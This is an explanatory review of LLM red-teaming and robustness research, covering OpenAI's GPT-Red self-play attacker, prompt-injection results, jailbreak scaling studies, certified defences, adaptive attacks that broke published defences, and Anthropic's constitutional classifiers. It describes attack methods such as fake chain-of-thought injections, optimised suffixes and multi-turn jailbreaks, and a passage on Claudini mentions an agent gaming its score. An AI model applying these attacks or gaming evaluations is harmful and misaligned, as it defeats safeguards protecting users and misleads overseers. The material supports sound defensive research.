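Early runs with a single defender often went wrong because the attacker settled on one narrow style of attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had already observed that automated attackers were usually either diverse or effective, and rarely both. OpenAI responded by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single trick would beat them all. In one early run against nine fixed models, the researchers took the attacks that had broken one model and replayed them against the other eight.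 The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

The best evidence for this view is a smaller experiment that changed only the attacker. Some defenders trained against an ordinary model prompted to attack, some against the same kind of model with the ability to test drafts, and some against an attacker that was itself learning (self-play). The last group gained robustness fastest and ended up the most robust. The experiment used a smaller model in the GPT-5 series and averaged scores over benchmarks for direct injection. OpenAI's own trained attackers had generated most of the attacks in those benchmarks, so the comparison probably favours self-play somewhat.

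### What GPT-Red could break, and what GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI tested the finished attacker on rebuilt scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this gap probably comes from being able to test drafts against the defender. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it submitted a single attack, and much better once it could test drafts. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 with the same access, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

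GPT-Red also worked against at least one real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The clearest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats it as its own. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI had not yet trained its models against GPT-Red's forerunners. (The announcement dates their first use to GPT-5.3 and the technical paper to GPT-5.2.) But much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6,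 and nobody has published a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red for comparison.

OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct injections than its best production model had four months earlier. That ratio is hard to interpret without the actual failure rates, since drops from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

The 0.05% failure rate is per attempt, averaged over environments held out of training, so about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections still worked on Sol. TechRepublic reported a rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks, or about one in 27. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 54% of the time. This overstates the risk when cases differ in difficulty, but even a much lower figure would be a lot for an agent that reads strangers' emails all day.

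Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded entire datasets, and the whole domain of coding agents, from training and used them for testing. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some tests contain labelling errors and ambiguous cases that make a score of 100% impossible, so the true rates are somewhat higher, but they are still far below the 99.95% implied by the direct-injection figure.

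The results were better on the competition scenarios, where GPT-Red could test drafts of its attacks on GPT-5.6 but succeeded in under 4% of its attempts. After a person corrected one grading error, the results also showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack human competitors wrote for the 2025 contest. This second test has the advantage of using attacks that didn't come from GPT-Red, but it is static because they were written before GPT-5.6 existed.

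### Self-play on harmful requests

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to refusal in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite score on both counts. Because the attacker can win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it, the defender has a reason not to refuse everything.

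Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, where a score below zero means the answer was unsafe and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The attacker tries to minimize the score and the defender tries to maximize it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, no prompt draws an unsafe answer. If one did, the attacker would gain by sending it, and the defender could then gain by refusing it for a score of zero. At least one side would have a reason to change, so this could not be an equilibrium.

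The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Training has to reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues admit is hard in practice. The attacker must be able to consider every possible prompt, whereas a real one explores only a tiny fraction of them. And "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the reward model scores it that way.

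The experiments, on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, are therefore the better evidence. For models that had already had ordinary safety training, self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95% on 14 benchmarks. It also produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of meaning, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker kept repeating a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. OpenAI saw the same narrowing in its own runs, so it seems to be a general problem with training against a single fixed target.

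### Whether attack or defence gains more from computing power

When attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, a stronger training attacker helps only if the defence gains enough from the extra computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used classifiers, which sort text into two categories such as spam and not spam, because it is then clear whether an attack has succeeded.

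Adversarial training worked well at first. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues took the computing power D spent on adversarial training and asked how much an attacker would need, A, to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task the relation was roughly

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1 for every model size.

When s is below 1, doubling the training less than doubles what the attacker must spend, so the attacker gains if both sides double their spending. If s were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much.

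Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage. Howe and colleagues think that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That extrapolates a long way from models of this size. They also note that less compute-intensive ways of finding attacks, such as searching inside the model, could change the trend in the defender's favour. The developer also spends compute on training only once, while the attacker in these experiments spent it again on every text. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would avoid most of that repeated computation.

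Their transfer tests bear more directly on GPT-Red. Models trained against GCG, a strong attack that appends an optimised string, also became robust to a weaker attack of the same kind. When the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably did, although they ran that test only once per model. Training against a strong attacker can therefore protect a model against similar but weaker attackers, but moving the string can undo much of the benefit.

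*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using chat models and jailbreaks, counted the calculations an attacker needs before half of the harmful requests in a test set succeed. With GCG, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as many calculations as the 0.5-billion version, but with an attack that cycles through ready-made templates it took only 2.8 times as many. Even the factor of 20 overstates the larger model's resistance, because it has 14 times as many parameters and each GCG step therefore takes about 14 times as many calculations. Only the remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from needing more steps.

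They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. With ten attempts per request, the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request after each refusal, fell from 98% to 75% with the extra training. The rate for templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. This shows that more safety training can leave a model weaker against a different kind of attack. It doesn't refute OpenAI's approach, because the training was not self-play against a frontier attacker.

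### Thinking before answering

A developer can also use computing power for defence when the model answers. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it replies. Reasoning about what the user is really asking for might expose a disguised request that a quick reply would miss. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". Zaremba and colleagues suggested in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer can reliably make it more robust.

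Extra reasoning combines naturally with training against strong attackers, but it has drawbacks. The developer pays for it on every request, including the harmless ones. It also gives attackers something new to imitate. The fake chain-of-thought attacks worked because GPT-5.1 treated fake reasoning as its own. The protection may also depend on how long the model is allowed to reason. Wallace and colleagues tested their models at roughly the "high" reasoning setting, which is not how most people use ChatGPT.

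### From prompt injection to refusal

GPT-Red's successes are nearly all in prompt injection. Its training included jailbreaks, in single messages and longer conversations, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less jailbreak training, and they plan to add more. The attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. They conclude that GPT-Red also helped make GPT-5.6 robust to "other types of attacks", but they present robustness results only for prompt injection.

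Learning to refuse jailbreaks is probably harder than learning to ignore instructions hidden in content such as emails. A hidden instruction has no authority, however reasonable it sounds, so the model can learn a fairly general rule about whose instructions count. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey in most things, so the model has to work out what the answer could be used for. The same chemistry question may come from a student or a poisoner.

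Jailbreaks are also harder to score than direct injections. In many of the direct-injection tasks, a short program can check whether the defender revealed a secret number. For jailbreaks, OpenAI scored each answer by how close it came to a maximally harmful one, and the attacker could exploit gaps in the scoring. For example, the researchers had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a translation, because the answer would have given the user nothing new. A stronger attacker will find more of these gaps, and the defender will then learn from the wrong scores.

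The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 contains the closest thing to a test of whether the benefits of training against GPT-Red's injections carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI ran its many-turn jailbreaks against the new Sol and Luna models for ChatGPT, and the models performed "comparably to recent predecessors". If the training had also made refusals much harder to break, one might have expected a visible improvement.

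The result is weak evidence, though. The August models were different releases from the July ones, which stayed in use in OpenAI's coding tools. OpenAI tested them without system safeguards and at their lowest reasoning settings, where any benefit from longer reasoning would be smallest. It calls the results directional and warns that they vary more when the attacker gets many attempts, because a mistake by either the model or the grader can then decide the score. A flat score also doesn't rule out progress. On the update's test of known prompt injections, every model listed, including GPT-5.3 Instant, scored at least 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement.

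OpenAI's jailbreak result doesn't support the idea that GPT-Red has already strengthened refusal, but it also can't show that self-play would fail if OpenAI trained on jailbreaks at the same scale.

### Beating the attacker one trained against

Even within prompt injection, the order of training matters. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and had GPT-Red attack the result. The test was partly adaptive, because GPT-Red could test draft attacks on GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red's training had ended before GPT-5.6 was finished, so it could not train against the finished model.

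In OpenAI's controlled self-play runs, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. OpenAI also says that scaling up self-play has kept uncovering new threats that break existing models. Its researchers see this as a "flywheel", because each new weakness becomes training data for the next model. An attacker outside the company would see the same discoveries as a supply of weaknesses in the model now on sale.

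If GPT-Red is stronger than most people who will attack GPT-5.6, and works in similar ways, then a low success rate for GPT-Red suggests that GPT-5.6 will resist most of them. The transfer from GCG to the weaker attack in Howe and colleagues' experiments supports this. A low success rate is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 will resist someone who writes in a place GPT-Red never controlled, or who changes several documents at once, because GPT-Red could normally alter only one tool response or a small set of files.

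A more convincing test would give a new attacker, built by someone else from a different model, enough computing power to train against the finished GPT-5.6. Shah and colleagues did this on a small scale, training a new attacker against each of their defended models. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks so far is testing by the UK's AISI, which broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round.

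## The case that training cannot guarantee refusal

AISI's results fit a more sceptical view, in which adversarial training protects a model against attacks that resemble the ones the developer searched for, but the attacker acts later and is free to try something else. The attacks covered by training are only some of the things a person could type, so the worst possible attack is always at least as bad as the worst one covered. A good score on the covered attacks doesn't tell the developer how much worse it is. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, states that "real attacks will inevitably be out of distribution", meaning unlike the examples the model trained on.

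Sceptics support this view with a mathematical argument and a long record of broken defences. The record is the stronger evidence, but the mathematics helps explain it.

### A proof that a harmful prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model still has some chance of showing. They treat the model as a mixture of two components:

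P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is an ill-behaved component that tends to produce bad text, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α very small. But a prompt changes the weights, much as evidence changes a belief. After the model reads a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

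α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that the ill-behaved component would be far more likely to write therefore pushes the whole model towards that component.

The proof needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the ill-behaved component's expected score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the two components must stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed amount β on average. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about

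(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences.

The bound depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. In experiments with Llama models and traits such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β = 5, ε = 0.01 and log(1/α) = 18, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and the bound is 4.8 sentences. Raising log(1/α) to 30 makes the starting weight about 160,000 times smaller but increases the bound to only 7.2 sentences.

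Adding similar safeguards doesn't change this result much. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log(n)/β, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5. A fixed opening instruction to behave well forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies.

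Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. Text from this copy turned the chat model's answers disagreeable within a few sentences, close to the three the theory predicted.

The theorem is less general than its title suggests, because it assumes a fixed α. That assumption fails for a model that refuses with the same high probability after every sentence, whatever came before. Under such a model, a run of harmful text would become exponentially less likely as it grew, so no fixed share of the model could consist of a component that keeps producing such text, and the proof would not apply. In effect, Wolf and colleagues assume that enough bad text will lead a model to produce more of it. Their experiment suggests that this was true of one chat model and a personality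 trait, but it doesn't show that it is true of a model trained specifically to refuse in the middle of a bad conversation. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, whereas a dangerous protocol needs many correct ones.

The theorem also doesn't show how hard the prompt is to find. The proof gets its prompt by sampling from P₋, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to that component in real applications. The stand-in they used for it required the model's weights. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the prompt's length, so shorter prompts may exist, but it holds no matter how long an attacker would need to find one.

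### What a certificate covers

Defenders can also prove that no attack in a stated set will succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A defence with such a proof is called certified. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) developed a certified defence called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It works with any safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe.

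Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. The program runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, running the filter again after each removal, until it has removed 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One version is the original request without the gibberish, so if the filter catches the plain request, the program will block the attack, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches is therefore the guaranteed minimum share that the program will block under this kind of attack.

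With Llama 2 as the filter, that minimum was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests, and the program passed 97% of safe prompts. A much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task caught all the harmful requests and passed 98% of the safe ones.

The number of versions the program has to check rises steeply if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a 100-token prompt with one block of up to 20 added tokens at an unknown position, the program has to check about 2,000 versions. If the attacker can scatter those tokens, the program has to check every way of deleting up to 20 of the 100 tokens, which is more than 10^20 versions. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

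Randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition, gets its guarantee from a vote. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. A small change to the picture hardly affects which noisy copies the program is likely to produce, so it can't overturn a large majority.

With text, the program could delete tokens at random instead of adding noise. Say it keeps each token with probability q, and the filter flags a share p of the copies it makes of the plain request. If an attacker adds d tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability (1 − q)^d, so the filter still flags at least

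p × (1 − q)^d

of the copies. If q is 0.1, this can guarantee a majority against at most six added tokens, and only if the filter recognises nearly every request from a tenth of its words. Kumar and colleagues found that erase-and-check gives much better guarantees than smoothing. It can block a prompt on the strength of a single flagged version because, as they point out, attackers have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful.

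Both methods rely on the harmful request appearing word for word among the attacker's additions. If an attacker rewrites the request, translates it or spreads it over ten messages, the program has no original to recover. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work.

More computing power alone would not solve this. A certificate needs an exact description of the changes it covers, and nobody has one for "every text that asks for the same thing". In practice, a person or another model has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and an attacker can fool that judge too. A program that could reliably recognise every rewording of a harmful request would itself be a perfect filter, which developers don't have.

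### Defences that passed their own tests

Without a certificate, the only way to assess a defence is to attack it, and researchers have often attacked their own defences too weakly. This happened first in image recognition, where Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a number of published defences had only made gradients useless to the standard attack programs. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and attacks designed for each defence found them. The approach of Madry and colleagues, which searches for new attacks throughout training, provided real robustness, though according to Nasr and colleagues only against the kind of attack used in training.

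Language models have a similar history. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that simply changing the grammar of harmful requests could defeat refusal training. That year, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which seemed more promising because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Their training disrupts the hidden states associated with harmful answers, so that the model becomes incoherent when it starts to produce one, whatever the prompt.

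*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences on Llama 3 8B, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. It also tested CYGNET, a closed model from the same work as circuit breakers. Experienced red teamers used an ordinary chat window to try to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request, with at most 30 minutes per person and without seeing one another's attempts. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the apparent successes.

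The red teamers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. On the three open defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. CYGNET's developers had reported that no attack they tried succeeded, but the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training. About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one message.

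The result for latent adversarial training is especially informative because the method searches for new attacks throughout training, so an outdated collection of attacks can't explain its failure. But it searches among small shifts to the model's hidden states, and these apparently didn't prepare the model for a conversation with a patient attacker. Coalson and Hong reported low attack success rates against this method, but none of the six attacks behind those rates involved a conversation with a human.

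Automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than the open circuit-breaker model did, yet people broke it more often.

Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks, because the people could use several messages and choose among three randomness settings, while the automated attacks had a single message. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more. The success rates also depended on what the attackers knew. In a separate test, the red teamers spent 240 hours trying to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model trained to forget it. They succeeded less often than against any of the four refusal defences, but more often than the automated attacks. Most had no background in biology, and Li and colleagues suspect that expertise would have helped.

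### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues turned this kind of testing into a general procedure. The attacker proposes an attack, scores the response, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. They ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and with people. For each defence they chose the approach they thought most likely to work. They gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

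Three of the twelve defences relied on training the model. Circuit breakers failed on all the harmful requests in the test. StruQ, which trains a model to follow instructions only from the proper part of its input, failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of the scenarios tested.

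The table gives the AgentDojo results for four models without any outside filter. The last column counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded within its limit of 800 queries.

| Model | Scenarios broken by the static attack | Scenarios broken by the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
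| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The search needed more than twice as many queries against Meta-SecAlign as against the original Llama model, so the training had an effect, but 37 queries is still very few. Meta-SecAlign's developers had trained it on simple injections in a setting without tools, so AgentDojo was a harder test than the training had prepared it for. GPT-5 Mini, which had no added academic defence, resisted the attacks best. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break most of its remaining scenarios, but they didn't test this.

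They blame the failure of the three trained defences on training against fixed or weak attacks, but one of their other targets suggests that training with a live attacker may not be enough either. Data Sentinel is a prompt-injection detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective, so that it would face attacks designed to get past it. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every trial and made the protected model do the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model would. The comparison is loose because Data Sentinel is not a chat model, but a min-max objective clearly does not guarantee protection if the attacks used in training are too narrow.

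The human part of the study was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered only prompt injection, so its results are not direct evidence about jailbreaks. Participants beat all 40 challenges, each of which paired a model with a task and sometimes a defence.

The participants as a group broke all 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69%. The group had an advantage because a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, whereas the search got one run. The best individual broke 75%, but two other people who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the search.

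Most submissions failed even on challenges that somebody eventually beat. In one scenario against GPT-5 Mini, with its default reasoning setting and no added defence, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded. A developer could accurately report that the model resisted 99.8% of submissions, even though people had broken it.

### Leaving the search to AI

Adaptive attacks used to need a specialist to study each defence and write new code for it. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents doing this work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, more than 30 published programs that search for attacks, along with their results and a script to score new programs. The agent then spent about 100 rounds writing search programs, testing them and using the results to try to improve them.

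On Meta-SecAlign 70B, the agent's best program succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier program, with automatically tuned settings, had succeeded in 82%. The agent had never worked on Meta-SecAlign. It had developed its program on three small, unrelated models, using an abstract task that involved neither prompt injection nor harmful requests. A defender therefore can't assume that a new attack program will work only on the model it was written for.

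In another experiment, the agent directly attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent's best program got 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best published program.

These results have limits. An attack on Meta-SecAlign counted as a success if the model printed a set word, which is much easier than getting it to carry out a complicated malicious task. An attacker who fools a safety classifier still has to get a harmful answer from the model behind it. The agent mostly recombined known techniques, and it did far worse when the researchers withheld the library of earlier programs. At one point it also started gaming the score, for example by searching through random seeds, but this didn't help on new test cases.

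Even so, the agent found a stronger attack than researchers had published, with little human effort. *Claudini* argues that a defence should, at minimum, survive such attacks before anyone calls it robust. That seems reasonable, especially since developers can run the same kind of agent before publishing a defence.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to write jailbreak attacks. Its targets were two larger open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. The requests concerned weapons, explosives and illegal drugs.

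The hardest test used requests on which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed, with a separate attacker trained for each request. Between 26% and 61% of single attempts then succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the request. The average success rate against Gemma ranged from less than 1% to 50%, and some training runs produced no successful attack.

They also trained attackers on eight requests together and tested them on 39 others, where 44% of attempts succeeded against Gemma and 54% against GPT-OSS-120B. An earlier training method reached 60% and 63%, so the new method's advantage is limited to training on one difficult request at a time. Both results support the sceptical case, because with either method a small model learned to attack much larger ones, and its attacks also worked on requests it had not trained on.

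A language model judged these answers under strict criteria, including whether they were technically credible. A credible answer may still be wrong, so the study's success rates don't show how many answers would have worked in practice.

### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders can reasonably object that much of the newest evidence comes from attacks that require access to the model's weights, which most people who attack a commercial model don't have. *Claudini*'s programs need gradients from the model under attack, and Burzyński and colleagues trained their attacker with modified copies of the target. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, raised the average harmfulness score of specially hardened models from 6% to 70% by changing their internal activations, which ChatGPT users can't do.

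The objection fails for open-weight models. It also fails for Li and colleagues' red teamers, who had only a chat window, and for the contestants, who could only submit text and watch what the agent did. It applies to only some of the other attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Their attack on circuit breakers used the model's word probabilities, which a company can withhold, but the search that broke Meta-SecAlign worked from the model's responses.

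A related objection, that real attackers can't make unlimited attempts, is weak for the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large budget, so their success rates don't estimate what an ordinary user would achieve. But their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Li and colleagues' red teamers typically needed less than 20 minutes. The objection may be stronger where a company watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts.

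Limits on attempts may also matter more than earlier work implied. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters by sending them many slightly altered copies of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues' formula for repeated sampling has a fixed exponent, but in Biroli's model the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts, so the most resistant requests succeed after fewer attempts than that formula would predict. Five numbers fitted to results from at most 100 altered copies per request predicted the results at 10,000. Most of the tests altered the embeddings directly, which again requires the weights, although Biroli found the same general pattern when altering the text's characters.

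Defenders can also argue that academic defences are trained on a small scale. Li and colleagues tested circuit breakers and latent adversarial training on a model with 8 billion parameters, with far less computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-Red. None of the attacks described here targeted a model with adversarial training on GPT-Red's scale, so they can't show that such training fails. GPT-5 Mini's relatively good result is some evidence that commercial training works better, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell which part of that training helped.

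A larger budget lets the developer search more of the possible attacks, but attackers can still look among the rest, which is how they beat the smaller defences. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that this remains a problem at the largest scale, even with additional safeguards around the model.

The best reply is that a defence can be useful without a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence can't count as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. This is a sensible test for a claim of robustness, but a poor measure of how much harm a defence prevents. They broke every filter they tested, yet they still call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Meta-SecAlign's training stopped few attacks, but it made successful ones slower to find.

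A system can be secure even if attacks on it are possible in principle. An attacker could break most ciphers by trying every key, for example, but this would take longer than anyone has. Wolf and colleagues likewise prove only that a suitable prompt exists, which is compatible with a model that nobody could jailbreak in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could be secure in this way, but they distinguish it from one that can be broken with a few days of GPU time.

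No refusal-trained model yet justifies the comparison with encryption. Cryptographers have public estimates of how much computation the best known attacks need, and they choose key lengths that make those attacks infeasible, but developers of language models have no such estimate for the easiest jailbreak. They can measure how long particular attackers took, but a new method can make that measurement obsolete, as happened when red teamers jailbroke CYGNET through an ordinary chat window.

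## The case for protecting the whole system and not only the model

Developers release models without such an estimate. Some assume that people will jailbreak the model, so they rely on defence in depth, with filters and monitoring around it. If an attack gets past both the model and the filter, someone who finds it in the logs can close the account and retrain the filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats training a model to behave well, detecting misuse and controlling access as separate kinds of safeguard.

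This approach still uses adversarial training, but much of it now goes into the filters, which learn from generated attacks as a model would.

### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built for this purpose. The researchers had first tried fine-tuning a model on attacks that worked against it, but the protection didn't reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code. A separate filter has a simpler job, because it only has to decide whether to block something. Retraining it also can't make the chat model worse at other things, which adversarial training often did.

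Training the filter starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it should allow an explanation of household chemicals and block advice on purifying restricted ones. The list of permitted topics is essential for limiting over-refusal.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category and answers them, which gives the filter harmful and harmless examples. A program creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Another model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over many messages. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. As described, the attack generator works from known techniques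 and doesn't search for attacks against the latest version of the filter at every step, so the procedure is looser than the min-max loop.

Anthropic trained two filters this way, an input filter for the user's prompt and an output filter for the model's answer. After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer is cut off.

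The output filter is awkward to train because a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Let s_t be the filter's raw score at token t. During training, its prediction is

(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of the run. At the start, every token gives the filter its own feedback, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the filter works in use, since one score above the threshold ends the answer for good.

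### The prototype and its successor

Anthropic put prototype filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the filtered system. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

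An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. Many high-scoring answers were also less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants had reworded the question to be more innocent, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

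One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the filter had flagged the content correctly and a bug had then let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the bug.

The prototype's big weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Nobody could sell a chatbot like that.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to 16% of them, probably a low figure because so many participants had changed what the question meant. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the input filter to 2%, and adding the output filter to 0.5%. The filters clearly accounted for most of the reduction, though this was a static test, in which attackers could not adapt their prompts to each combination.

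For the next version, Anthropic used a smaller model as the filter, wrote many more rules about harmless content and covered only chemical weapons. It tested this version on thousands of generated jailbreak prompts, including some that used techniques it had left out of training. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

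### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to break it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post on the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

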